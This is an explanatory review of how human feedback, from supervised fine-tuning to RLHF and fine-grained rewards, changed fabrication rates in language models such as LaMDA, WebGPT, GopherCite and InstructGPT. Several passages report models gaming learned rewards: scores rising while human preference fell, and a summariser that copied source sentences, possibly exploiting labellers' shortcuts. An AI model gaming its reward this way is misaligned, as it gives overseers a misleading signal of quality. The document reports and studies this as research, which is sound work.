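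OpenAI trained text-davinci-002, a successor to GPT-3, with a method it called FeedME. The method was supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations and on model samples that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. *Update to mysteries of mode collapse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, relays this description from OpenAI and corrects an earlier assumption that the model was a product of RLHF. The next version, text-davinci-003, was trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model, as the data-labelling company Scale explains in *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* The InstructGPT models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) also began with fine-tuning on demonstrations, before labellers ranked outputs.

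Keeping only answers with the top rating discards most of the information the labellers provided. An answer rated 6 because of one invented date is excluded just like an answer rated 1. And since the rating covered overall quality, a fluent answer with an invention that the labeller overlooked could get a 7, and the model would then learn to imitate the whole answer, including the invention.

### Rejected drafts as input

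When a person corrects a bad answer, a developer can fine-tune the model with the bad answer as part of the input and the corrected text as the target.

```
L(θ) = − log p_θ( corrected text | context, rejected draft, evidence )
```

A model can learn to revise a draft using evidence. Google trained its dialogue model LaMDA this way (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022, *LaMDA*). Crowdworkers read the model's statements and decided whether each one contained a claim that needed checking. Common knowledge and inventions about the character the model was playing did not need a source. For other claims, the workers queried a set of tools, including a search system and a calculator. They could then rewrite the statement to fit the results and add links to any web pages they used.

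Each of these sessions produced two kinds of training example. In the first, the input is the conversation and the draft, and the target is the worker's query. In the second, the input also includes the search result, and the target is either another query or the rewritten statement. If the draft gave Rafael Nadal's age as 31, for instance, the first target would be a query about his age, and the second would be a statement that he is 35. The team collected about 40,000 dialogue turns with queries and rewrites, and another 9,000 with labels for whether the model had carried out these steps correctly.

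After training, LaMDA ran the same procedure on its own drafts. When a user asked about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, LaMDA drafted a reply saying that she had inspired Miró. It then searched for both names and found nothing to support the claim. The final reply left out Miró and instead mentioned that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement, with a link to a museum page.

Crowdworkers evaluated the model by checking 784 replies in conversations on many topics. Thoppilan and colleagues report what share of the replies that make claims about the world are supported, which they call groundedness, and what share of all replies make supported claims. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the share of replies that make any such claim. Subtracting the second figure from that result gives the share of all replies that contain an unsupported claim, shown in the last column below.

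| Training stage (137 billion parameters) | Supported, among replies with claims | Supported, among all replies | Unsupported, among all replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 57.9% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| After tuning for quality and safety | 67.9% | 50.5% | 23.9% |
| After adding search and rewriting | 73.2% | 62.3% | 22.8% |

Groundedness rose by 15.3 points, 10 of them before the model could search. In that earlier stage, crowdworkers had labelled whether replies were sensible, specific, interesting and safe, but not whether they were factually correct. Classifiers trained on these labels selected dialogue for fine-tuning and chose among the model's candidate replies. People may be less likely to call a reply sensible if it contains an obvious mistake, which could explain the early gain, but the published scores aren't enough to confirm this.

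The last stage added 5.3 points, but it introduced the search tools and the human rewrites together, so the scores do not separate their effects. This stage hardly changed how often a user received an unsupported claim, since the drop of 1.1 points in the last column is within sampling error. Groundedness rose mainly because LaMDA made more claims, and most of the additional ones had support. LaMDA still made some claims that no source supported. For example, when asked about the fashion designer Alexander McQueen, it recommended the film *The Queen* for its display of his designs.

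#### Edits to summaries

A summarisation model is given its source, so the effect of the corrections can't be confused with that of a search. Liu, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback*, had annotators check 2,561 summaries of XSum articles by PEGASUS, one of the best summarisers of the time. An annotator first decided whether the article supported the summary, then explained why, pointing to a sentence in the article as evidence. If there was an error, the annotator also wrote instructions for fixing it and corrected the summary with as few changes as possible. The annotators found errors in 1,821 summaries (71.1%).

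In one example, PEGASUS summarised a story about whether the BBC had faked a chase between an iguana and snakes. The summary called the programme *Planet Earth II*, and the annotator deleted the name because it was not in the article. The name is correct, so the edit made the summary more faithful to the article but removed a true detail. Deleting and replacing information were the most common instructions, and annotators mostly used deletion for material from outside the article. The edited summaries were roughly 13% shorter relative to their articles, and the share of words not found in the article fell from 79% to 70%.

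Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned T0pp, a model with 11 billion parameters, to make the edits, using a training set of only 701 faulty summaries. The table shows the results when the model received the article and the faulty summary, with or without human help. The first two scores are automatic, one from a version of Goyal and Durrett's detector and the other from a method that compares answers to questions. The last column shows how many words the model's edit shares with the annotator's.

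| Version of the summary | Detector | Question answering | Word overlap with human edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.704 | 1.837 | 76.0 |
| Model edit without human help | 0.835 | 2.248 | 77.0 |
| Model edit with a human explanation | 0.899 | 2.437 | 81.8 |
| Model edit with human instructions | 0.904 | 2.470 | 88.7 |
| Human edit | 0.905 | 2.550 | 100 |

With instructions, the model nearly matched the human edits, but a person had already found the error and decided how to fix it. The second row, where the model had no instructions, is more relevant to automatic correction. There the model closed 58% to 65% of the gap in scores between the original summaries and the human edits, depending on the judge, which is a lot for 701 examples. Yet its edits were barely closer to the human ones than the unedited summaries were, so it must often have changed something else. The automatic judges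 gave those changes good scores, but human readers would have to check whether the model had corrected the error or just removed words that lowered the score.

Liu and colleagues also trained a model to predict the feedback before writing the edit, and it did better than a model that wrote only the edit. This suggests that human explanations can be useful as training targets even when nobody is available to give feedback on new summaries.

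### Demonstrations, selection and reinforcement learning compared

For long answers to open questions, OpenAI had people do the whole task, including the search, instead of editing drafts. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave GPT-3 a text-based web browser with commands to search, follow links, scroll and quote passages. After browsing, the model wrote an answer from the passages it had quoted. Contractors used the same browser to produce about 6,200 demonstrations, and the model learned to predict their commands and answers. This is supervised fine-tuning, which the paper calls behaviour cloning.

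Contractors also made about 21,500 comparisons between answers with references. They did not have to research the facts independently, and they counted a claim as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. Unsupported information was the most important criterion in the overall rating, but the third in the instructions for OpenAI's earlier work on Reddit summaries. Contractors sometimes also marked the support for each claim, but the team used only the overall ratings for training. The team tried making the reward model predict some of the other labels too, but this did not make it significantly more accurate.

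The team trained a reward model on the comparisons. They used it to choose the best of up to 64 answers (best-of-n) and as the reward in reinforcement learning, with the usual penalty for moving away from the demonstration model. Compared with single answers from the demonstration model, people preferred the best-of-64 answers 68% of the time and the answers after reinforcement learning 58% of the time. Combining the two methods gave little benefit over best-of-64 alone.

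Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons. Sampling 64 answers lets the model visit many more websites and then keep the best attempt. The reward model was also trained mostly on answers from the demonstration model and from best-of-n, so it may have judged answers from the model trained with reinforcement learning less accurately. Finally, the researchers had tuned the demonstration model carefully, which alone closed much of the gap they had first seen between it and the model trained with reinforcement learning.

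The model seems to have learned something from the comparisons that it could not learn from the demonstrations. People preferred the best-of-64 answers to the contractors' own answers 56% of the time. Imitation alone would not be expected to produce this result, although a model might exceed 50% by making fewer careless mistakes. Collecting more demonstrations would have been an expensive way to get the same improvement. Doubling their number raised the reward score by about 0.13, while a preference of 68% corresponds to a difference of about 0.75. If that trend continued, it would take nearly six doublings to make up that difference, or more than 300,000 demonstrations at 15 minutes each.

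But these preferences are for answers as a whole. Nakano and colleagues did not directly measure whether WebGPT fabricated less than GPT-3, because labellers found subtle hallucinations hard to spot. They believed it did, partly because people judged its answers about as accurate as those of the human demonstrators. WebGPT's remaining fabrications were typically mistakes in paraphrasing or combining sources.

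#### Answers with a quotation

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind system that made it easier to check whether a source supported an answer. GopherCite started from a language model with 280 billion parameters. It sent the user's question to Google Search, read the results and wrote an answer followed by a quotation from one of the pages. Software could force the quotation to match the page exactly. Raters judged whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true.

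To get demonstrations without paying people to write them, the researchers gave the untuned model a few examples in its prompt, had it generate tens of thousands of answers, and kept about 5,000 good ones after human review. They fine-tuned the model only on answers that raters had marked as both plausible and supported. They stopped after 60 steps because they wanted the model to learn the format without losing its general abilities.

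This fine-tuning left out rejected answers, but they helped train the reward model. That model learned to predict which answer people preferred, using 33,242 rated pairs. It was also trained to predict whether each answer was both plausible and supported. The raters and the model saw the quotation but not the rest of the page, so neither could check the page for context that would show the quotation to be misleading. Menick and colleagues went through the loop of sampling, rating and training four times for short answers and twice more for longer ones.

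The table shows the percentage of answers that human raters judged both plausible and supported in a new round of ratings. Natural Questions contains short factual questions that people typed into Google, and ELI5 contains Reddit posts asking for explanations.

| How the system produced the answer | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted model that writes its own quotation | not tested | 20.7 |
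| Prompted model, quotation chosen by word overlap | not tested | 42.1 |
| Fine-tuned on approved answers, one sample | 50.4 | 36.4 |
| Reinforcement learning added, one sample | 60.9 | 46.3 |
| Fine-tuned on approved answers, best of 64 | 80.0 | 57.9 |
| Reinforcement learning added, best of 64 or 16 | 74.8 | 66.9 |
| Human answer with human-selected evidence | 83.5 | none available |

The model trained only on approved answers failed about half the time on short questions and nearly two thirds of the time on long ones. Using the reward model to choose among 64 samples improved these results by 30 and 22 points, respectively. Reinforcement learning added about 10 points when the model gave a single answer, but when the reward model selected from several, it helped only on ELI5. The two best methods are hard to rank because the test sets had only 115 and 121 questions, which gives each percentage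 a margin of six to eight points. The large gain from selection is consistent with the WebGPT results. A model fine-tuned on approved answers can often write a supported answer, but it needs a separate method to select that answer, in this case a reward model trained partly on rejected answers.

The same reward score lets GopherCite answer "I don't know" when even its best sample scores badly. When it did so for about 30% of questions, the share of good answers among the rest rose from 80% to 90% on Natural Questions and from 67% to 80% on ELI5. However, a claim supported by a web page can still be false, and the training did not improve truthfulness on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

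### How much came from retrieval

Every version of GopherCite in the table could use search results, so search alone can't explain the differences between them. The gains from best-of-64 are the clearest evidence that human judgements helped, because the generator and the search engine stayed the same and only the choice of answer changed. Part of the gain may come from reading more pages, since different samples used different search results. But without the reward model, the system would have had no comparable way to choose among the samples.

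The benefit of fine-tuning on approved answers is less clear. A prompted model that wrote its own quotations scored 20.7% on ELI5, and fine-tuning raised this to 36.4%. But when software chose the quotation by word overlap, the prompted model reached 42.1%, which is no worse than the fine-tuned model's single answers, though it had the advantage of choosing from eight samples. Much of what the approved answers taught may therefore have been how to find a suitable quotation, which is not the same as making fewer false claims. None of these results shows what search itself contributed, because raters could not judge whether an answer was supported if it had no quotation.

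Changing the documents the fine-tuned model read made less difference than choosing the best of 64 answers. When the model read only Wikipedia pages instead of Google results, its score on short questions rose from 50.4% to 58.3% for single answers but fell from 80.0% to 74.8% for best-of-64 answers. Given the margins of error, neither change is strong evidence about which documents were better.

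WebGPT comes closer to separating the two causes. Nakano and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on 256 trivia questions, once by itself and once with WebGPT's answers as extra input. Adding the answers raised accuracy from 58.7% to 69.5%, and from 39.0% to 52.4% on questions that did not overlap with the dataset's training questions or answers. This version of WebGPT had learned from demonstrations but not from comparisons, and it wrote only one answer per question. So looking things up improved accuracy without anyone approving WebGPT's answers, although people had shown it how to use the browser.

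The demonstration model and the best-of-64 system both had the browser, so the preference results measure the effect of human comparisons. Together, these tests suggest that search and human comparisons each improved WebGPT. They do not show which mattered more, because one test measures correct trivia answers and the other measures which long explanation people preferred.

Search also helped people writing without a model. For the LaMDA project, crowdworkers wrote replies, some with access to the search tools and some without. Thoppilan and colleagues found that people made well-supported claims more often when they could look things up, and that the finished LaMDA was still far behind people with search.

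## How RLHF changed the signal and what happened to accuracy

RLHF combines supervised fine-tuning, a learned judge and reinforcement learning on the judge's score. The main difference from the earlier methods is that people choose the output they find better overall instead of marking unsupported statements. Between 2019 and 2022, three OpenAI projects trained models this way and checked their accuracy, with quite different results.

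### From comparisons to a trained generator

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes the procedure behind InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote answers for a set of some 13,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations. For a set of 33,000 prompts, the contractors then ranked between four and nine model outputs. A ranking of four outputs gives 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36. The reward model r learned from the pairs by minimising this loss:

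```
loss = − log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )          averaged over all pairs
```

Here y_w is the output that the contractor ranked higher, y_l is the other one, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns the difference in scores into the predicted probability that people prefer y_w. This is the preference loss that Böhm and colleagues used, in different notation. Ziegler and colleagues asked for the best of four outputs and extended the loss to four scores:

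```
loss = − log [ exp r(x, y_b) / Σ exp r(x, y_i) ]          summed over the four outputs y_i
```

The chosen output is y_b. (The paper prints this formula without the minus sign. Minimising that version would teach the reward model to give the chosen output the lowest score.)

The last step needs prompts but no new human labels. The generator answers each prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm called PPO updates the generator. PPO works on the same principle as REINFORCE but limits how much a single update can change the generator's probabilities. The full reward also includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

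```
R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log [ p_θ(y | x) / p_start(y | x) ]
```

Suppose training makes a summary ten times more probable than at the start. The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.3, so with the β of 0.05 that Stiennon and colleagues used, the penalty is 0.12. A lead of 0.12 in the reward model's score corresponds to a predicted preference of only 53%. The generator can therefore change a great deal for fairly small gains in predicted preference.

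Stiennon and colleagues showed why the penalty matters by training several generators against an early reward model with penalties of different strengths. People liked the summaries better after light training, but with further training the summaries got worse while the reward model's scores kept rising, until higher scores correlated with lower human preference. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes this pattern as typical of over-optimisation, since a learned reward is only a stand-in for quality.

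InstructGPT's training also mixed in some of GPT-3's original training text to keep the model from losing other abilities. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the whole procedure used less than 2% of the computation and data of the original training. This limited how much it could teach the model, and OpenAI describes it as "unlocking" abilities that GPT-3 already had. If that is right, any gain in accuracy probably comes from using the source better or claiming less, rather than from learning more facts.

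### What RLHF kept from earlier methods

| Part of RLHF | Earlier counterpart | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | Imitating answers that people wrote or approved | The result is the starting point for further training |
| Reward model | Entailment classifiers, error detectors and judges of quality | The labels are choices between whole outputs |
| Training on the score | REINFORCE with a fixed judge | People can compare the generator's new outputs, and developers can retrain the judge |

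Some of the changes predated RLHF. Böhm and colleagues had already trained a judge on overall quality, and the drift penalty came from earlier work on dialogue. But InstructGPT applied one kind of label to every task, from writing stories to summarising documents, so contractors didn't need a separate definition of an error for each task. The drawback was that the reward model had to learn from their choices how much an invented fact mattered.

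Having people judge the generator's own outputs is the more promising change for accuracy, because they can then catch new kinds of error that the generator starts making. Ziegler and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. In one run, labellers judged only summaries by the original model. In the other, they kept judging new summaries during training, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times. Both runs used 60,000 labels. People preferred the summaries from the second run 64% of the time according to the paper's table, or 71% according to its introduction. The researchers also noticed that the model from the first run often wrote inaccurate summaries, but they did not count the errors.

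Continuous labelling was hard to manage. By the time the quality checks identified a careless labeller, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers. Stiennon and colleagues switched to collecting labels in large batches and retrained their models between batches. Their final reward model learned from about 65,000 comparisons, of which more than 8,000 were between two summaries from generators already trained with reinforcement learning. For InstructGPT, most of the comparisons involved outputs of the supervised models, so its reward model had less training on the kind of output it would later score.

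### How a summary with a false detail can win

The Goldsmith story shows what a reward model can learn from overall preferences. Consider three summaries:

- Short: "Zac Goldsmith will stand for mayor of London."
- Full with an error: "Zac Goldsmith will stand for mayor of London, probably against Labour's Sadiq Khan. Boris Johnson will step down this year."
- Full and accurate: the same two sentences, but with "next year", as in the story.

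Suppose a labeller scores each quality from 1 to 7 and gives coverage a weight of 0.5, accuracy 0.3 and clarity 0.2. The scores and weights are invented.

| Summary | Coverage | Accuracy | Clarity | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3 | 7 | 7 | 5.0 |
| Full with an error | 6 | 4 | 7 | 5.6 |
| Full and accurate | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6.5 |

The summary with the error gains three points over the short one for coverage and loses three for accuracy, so it wins whenever the labeller gives coverage more weight. The label records only which summary won, so the reward model gets no information about the false date in the winning summary.

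A comparison between the two full summaries does favour the accurate one, however, so overall preferences still carry information about accuracy. Whether training reduces false details then depends on what the generator is able to write. Ziegler and colleagues give the formula for a generator that maximises the penalised reward perfectly:

```
p_best(y | x)  ∝  p_start(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )
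```

The formula multiplies each output's starting probability by a factor that grows with its reward. The next table applies it to two generators, with the weighted totals as rewards and β at 0.5. One generator initially writes the full and accurate summary 10% of the time, and the other, weaker one almost never does.

| Summary | Better generator, before | After | Weaker generator, before | After |
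|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 60.0% | 16.6% | 60.0% | 30.9% |
| Full with an error | 30.0% | 27.6% | 39.9% | 68.1% |
| Full and accurate | 10.0% | 55.7% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

The same reward slightly lowers the share of summaries with the false date for the better generator but raises it by 28 points for the weaker one. Halving β widens the gap, with the false date appearing in 7% of the better generator's summaries and 81% of the weaker one's. Real generators can write far more than three summaries, and PPO does not find the perfect solution, but the example shows how RLHF could reduce fabrication in one project and increase it in another even if labellers applied the same standards in both.

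### Accuracy through copying

Ziegler and colleagues compared four ways of getting summaries from the 774-million-parameter GPT-2: using the pretrained model with no further training (zero-shot), fine-tuning it on reference summaries, training it with RLHF alone, and fine-tuning it first and then applying RLHF. They themselves checked each version's summaries of 30 Reddit posts and 30 news articles and counted those that made only supported statements. The last two columns show how often a summary began with the first three words of its source, a rough sign of copying.

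| Training | Supported, Reddit | Supported, news | Same opening, Reddit | Same opening, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 1.3% | 10.4% |
| Supervised | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 1.5% | 9.4% |
| RLHF alone | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 28.3% | 77.6% |
| Supervised, then RLHF | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 7.9% | 16.6% |

RLHF alone produced by far the most accurate summaries, and the gains are too large to be due to chance, even with only 30 summaries per count. But that model had mostly learned to copy. It copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news, although nothing in its design encouraged copying. It was selective in what it copied, and hardly ever began a summary with a Reddit post's first words when the post opened with a greeting such as "hello".

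The model that had supervised training before RLHF copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news. It was barely more accurate than the supervised model, and with 30 summaries, a gain of three on Reddit or one on news could easily be chance. Both models paraphrased badly, often swapping names or combining sentences in ways that changed their meaning. So human comparisons did not teach the model to rephrase a source without error, at least at this size and with this labelling.

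#### Why the model copied

One of the two explanations Ziegler and colleagues offer is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and repetition but did not mention copying. The zero-shot model sometimes copied, and because those summaries were accurate, training reinforced copying.

This doesn't fully explain the labellers' other choices. They preferred the copying model's summaries to the human reference summaries 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news. They also preferred the output of a simple program that copied the first three sentences, 97% and 89% of the time. The researchers therefore suspected that some labellers used copying as a shortcut, because they could quickly check whether a sentence came from the source. If so, their labels measured copying rather than the quality the researchers had in mind.

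Stiennon and colleagues later found that their own, more carefully trained labellers also preferred the first three sentences of news articles to the reference summaries. They reviewed 143 of these judgements and looked closely at the 20 in which labellers had rated the copied sentences at least three points higher. In 13 of the 20, the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that the article lacked. The labellers had good reasons for these choices, so their preference for copied text on news doesn't have to come from a shortcut.

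On Reddit, however, Stiennon and colleagues' labellers rated simple copying poorly, whereas Ziegler and colleagues' labellers had strongly favoured it. This difference fits the idea of a shortcut better. The comparison isn't exact, because the later project used a filtered set of posts with references of a limited length. Still, much of the 26 out of 30 on Reddit may reflect how the earlier labellers worked rather than a considered preference for accuracy.

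### Coverage rose more than accuracy

Stiennon and colleagues used larger models, started reinforcement learning from a supervised summariser and monitored the labellers closely. People preferred summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to the Reddit users' own summaries 61% of the time. They preferred those from a supervised model ten times its size 43% of the time.

Labellers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 for accuracy, coverage, coherence and overall quality. The RLHF models beat the supervised ones on all four, especially on coverage. The larger RLHF model, with 6.7 billion parameters, scored 7 for overall quality on 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size. Coverage scores also correlated closely with overall scores across all the models. These results roughly match what the invented weights above imply, except that accuracy improved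 as well. The generators could evidently write summaries that were both fuller and more accurate, like the better generator in the example.

This time the gain didn't depend on more copying, at least in the larger model. Stiennon and colleagues measured copying by counting how many of a summary's word pairs also appeared, in the same order, in the post.

| Model | 1.3 billion parameters | 6.7 billion parameters |
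|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, with examples in the prompt | 66.7% | 61.4% |
| Supervised | 49.0% | 48.9% |
| RLHF | 53.3% | 46.0% |

This makes the 2020 result better evidence than the 2019 one that RLHF can improve accuracy in summaries that rephrase their source. However, the ratings came from the same group of labellers whose preferences the models had learned, so errors those labellers tended to overlook would be missing from both the training signal and the evaluation.

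#### What the reward model noticed

When Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward models by swapping the roles of the people in a summary, the larger model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. It would probably have scored a correct summary above one in which Khan, not Goldsmith, won the Conservative vote. This is an improvement on the entailment models of 2019.

The reward model was less reliable when the better summary was the shorter one. When labellers had improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model preferred the new version only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. The reward model may therefore be less likely than a person to prefer a summary that leaves out an unsupported year.

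The RLHF models wrote longer summaries. Length accounted for about a third of the difference in preference between the larger RLHF model and its supervised counterpart. After a correction for length, people still preferred the RLHF model's summaries to the references about 65% of the time. The published correction covers only overall preference, so it is unclear how the accuracy ratings would compare for summaries of equal length.

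### InstructGPT after each training step

InstructGPT extended RLHF from summaries to whatever customers asked of GPT-3. To collect the comparisons that trained the reward model, the researchers told contractors to put helpfulness first when choosing between outputs. For the final evaluation, they told the contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because they cared most about those qualities.

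Contractors also recorded, yes or no, whether an output contained made-up information. The researchers report the results for "closed-domain" tasks, such as summarising a text or answering a question about it, where the output should contain only information from the input. On these tasks, 41% of GPT-3's outputs contained made-up information, compared with 21% of InstructGPT's.

This halving is the figure that people usually quote for RLHF, but it covers two training steps. A results table in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* separates them:

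| Model | Outputs with made-up information |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 41.4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 7.8% |
| InstructGPT, after reinforcement learning | 17.2% |

The post gives 17.2%, while the paper gives 21%. The figures may belong to different versions of the model, since the researchers trained two with reinforcement learning, one with the original GPT-3 text mixed in and one without. With either figure, supervised fine-tuning accounts for the whole reduction, and the rate more than doubled after reinforcement learning.

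#### Did reinforcement learning make fabrication worse?

In the InstructGPT study, the RLHF model hallucinated at most half as often as GPT-3, but the published figures show that it hallucinated more often than the supervised model on closed-domain tasks. *How RLHF Preference Model Tuning Works* (2023) cites the study for the common claim that RLHF often makes hallucinations worse, which only the comparison with the supervised model supports.

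The strength of that support is harder to judge. Summarisation, questions about a given text and extraction made up only about 9% of the prompts in the reward model's dataset. The researchers had too few ratings to report each model size separately in the main results, so they pooled the ratings across sizes. If each model had 100 rated outputs, a gap between 7.8% and 17.2% would be just outside the usual margin for chance, and with several hundred it would be clearly outside it.

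Length is another possible explanation. The rating covers a whole output, so each additional statement is another chance for an error. Suppose each statement has a 4% chance of being made up. Then 7.8% of outputs with two statements would contain at least one made-up statement, compared with 18.5% of outputs with five. Reinforcement learning could have doubled the rate by making outputs longer, without making any single statement less reliable. On a separate test of toxic language, the researchers suspected that the supervised model was writing very short or broken responses. Nobody has published the error rate per statement for the closed-domain tasks, so this explanation has been neither confirmed nor ruled out.

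The distinction may not matter to a user, because a longer answer with an invention in it is still wrong. People preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of the largest supervised model about 73% of the time. This figure covers all kinds of prompts, nearly half of which asked for open-ended writing, where making things up is often the task. It fits the example in which a fuller output wins despite an error, but it doesn't show that contractors preferred the particular outputs with errors.

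#### The opposite result on TruthfulQA

A second test in the same paper, TruthfulQA, suggests the opposite. It provides no source text, so the model has to answer from memory. The table shows the results for models with 175 billion parameters, as graded by other trained models. In the last two columns, the prompt also told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain.

| Model | True | True and informative | True, told to be certain | True and informative, told to be certain |
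|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28.4% | 25.1% | 43.8% | 24.2% |
| Supervised | 51.5% | 27.1% | 85.2% | 20.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, no GPT-3 text mixed in | 75.5% | 75.2% | 94.4% | 58.8% |
| InstructGPT, GPT-3 text mixed in | 71.2% | 68.9% | 61.0% | 31.5% |

Without the extra instruction, 48.5% of the supervised model's answers were false, compared with 28.8% of InstructGPT's. Reinforcement learning also greatly increased the share of answers that were both true and informative. Nearly half of the supervised model's true answers gave no useful information.

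With the instruction, the order changes. Only 14.8% of the supervised model's answers were false, against 39.0% of InstructGPT's, but about 65% of the supervised model's were true and uninformative. The version of InstructGPT trained without the original GPT-3 text gave the fewest false answers, at 5.6%, and the most answers that were both true and informative. The rise in false answers after the instruction therefore can't be a general effect of reinforcement learning, since it occurred only in the version with GPT-3's original text mixed in, though the data don't show why.

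The supervised model's tendency to say little may also explain part of its low fabrication rate on closed-domain tasks, but TruthfulQA is too different from those tasks to settle that. Reinforcement learning seems to have increased the share of InstructGPT's outputs that added information to a given source. It also made answers from memory more informative and, with the ordinary prompt, more often true. The two tests therefore rule out a simple verdict that it increased or reduced fabrication.

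An example in the paper shows one kind of error that survived all the training. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT replied that some experts believe a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. It also admitted that no hard evidence supported this. The researchers trace such answers to a shortage of training prompts with false premises. They trace the model's excessive hedging to their own instructions, which told contractors to reward humility about uncertain claims. The reward model apparently learned to value cautious wording, which can accompany an invented claim as easily as a true one. (The researchers picked this example to illustrate mistakes, so it gives no indication of how common they were.)

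### Error labels inside RLHF

If a single preference mixes accuracy with everything else, developers can ask people to label errors separately and still use reinforcement learning. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. Their model answered questions from supplied Wikipedia passages. Annotators marked irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent parts of its answers, as well as statements that the passages contradicted or did not support. They also noted missing important information.

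The researchers trained a separate reward model for each of these problems. The one for relevance scores short segments of an answer, the one for factual errors scores each sentence, and the one for missing information scores the whole answer. The generator receives a score at the end of each segment:

```
R_t = Σ w_k · R_k( segment that ends at token t )  −  β · log [ p_θ(y_t | …) / p_start(y_t | …) ]
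```

R_k is the score from reward model k, and w_k is its weight. If no segment ends at token t, only the drift penalty applies there.

With a single overall reward, the full summary of the Goldsmith story, which includes the false date, scores 5.6 and the short summary scores 5.0. Training therefore makes both sentences of the full summary more probable, including the one about Johnson. A reward model for factual errors could instead give +1 to the sentence about Goldsmith and Khan and −1 to the one about Johnson. Training can then lower the probability of the second sentence without treating the first as equally bad. This resembles the word-level penalties of earlier supervised training, except that the labels apply to answers the model wrote itself.

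The weights also make the trade-off explicit. In ordinary RLHF, each labeller decides how many missing facts are as bad as one false statement, and the reward model learns some average of those decisions. Here the developer sets the weights and can change them without collecting new labels. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the reward for relevance favoured shorter answers, while the one for missing information favoured longer ones. A developer who put a large weight on missing information and a small one on factual errors would again give the summary with the false date the higher score.

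Human raters found fewer factual errors in this method's answers than in those from a supervised model or from RLHF with ordinary comparisons. Ordinary RLHF also reduced factual errors compared with supervised training, unlike in InstructGPT's closed-domain figures. The study tested a small generator on a single task with relevant passages always supplied, but it is further evidence that the reinforcement learning step doesn't always increase fabrication.

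The main drawback is the labour of marking errors, since annotators must compare each answer with its passages. *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) introduced RLFH, a method that replaces the annotators with automated checks. Software splits each answer into small factual statements and retrieves documents to check them against. A language model then judges whether each statement is true and how informative it is. RLFH converts these judgements into rewards for the tokens that expressed the statements, and PPO trains the generator as before. Scoring informativeness as well as truth is meant to prevent the generator from getting high rewards for answers that contain almost no information.

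In RLFH, the generator judges its own statements. This keeps the judge up to date with the generator; the OpenAI projects repeatedly collected new human labels for the same purpose. The retrieved documents provide some independent control, because the judge doesn't have to rely on its memory. But if the generator misreads a document when writing an answer, it may misread it again when checking that answer, and training would then reward the mistake. Comparing its verdicts with human verdicts on a sample of the same statements would show how often this happens.

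## What lower error rates can hide

A model's error rate can fall because it fabricates less per claim. It can also fall because the model copies more of its source, makes fewer claims or declines more questions, without getting better at stating any particular fact correctly.

### Copying

Ziegler and colleagues' most accurate model had mostly learned to copy. Copying and accuracy also go together more generally. *FEQA* (2020) reports more factual errors in sentences that rephrase their source more heavily. *Faithful or Extractive?* (Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues, 2021) therefore asks how much accuracy a summariser gains from copying alone.

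Copying from the source makes errors less likely but does not rule them out. Coverage measures copying as the percentage of a summary's words that come from the source. "Zac Goldsmith will stand for mayor of London" has 88% coverage, because only "stand" is missing from the source. "Sadiq Khan has won the vote to be the Conservative candidate for mayor of London" is false, even though it has 100% coverage.

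To measure how faithfulness usually varies with copying, Ladhak and colleagues sorted the Gigaword training pairs by the coverage of their headlines and split them into quarters. They fine-tuned a separate BART model on each quarter, with no special measures for accuracy. Three crowd workers then judged whether the source supported each of 200 outputs per model. The results for these four control models form a curve of faithfulness against copying, and a new method passes the test if it lies above the curve. The values in the table's fourth column come from linear interpolation between the controls.

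| Model | Coverage | Judged faithful | Curve at the same coverage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control, least copied quarter | 50.3% | 71.8% | | |
| Control, second quarter | 60.6% | 79.5% | | |
| Control, third quarter | 73.6% | 86.7% | | |
| Control, most copied quarter | 86.9% | 89.2% | | |
| Ordinary training on all pairs | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% | −3.8 |
| Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% | −0.6 |
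| Masked loss | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% | −1.2 |
| Selector trained on human labels | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% | +2.5 |

Kang and Hashimoto's loss truncation looks best when compared with ordinary training, gaining 3.8 points, while the selector gains less than one. But only the selector passes when compared with the curve. On a second dataset, of how-to articles, both the selector and Goyal and Durrett's masked loss pass, and loss truncation fails again.

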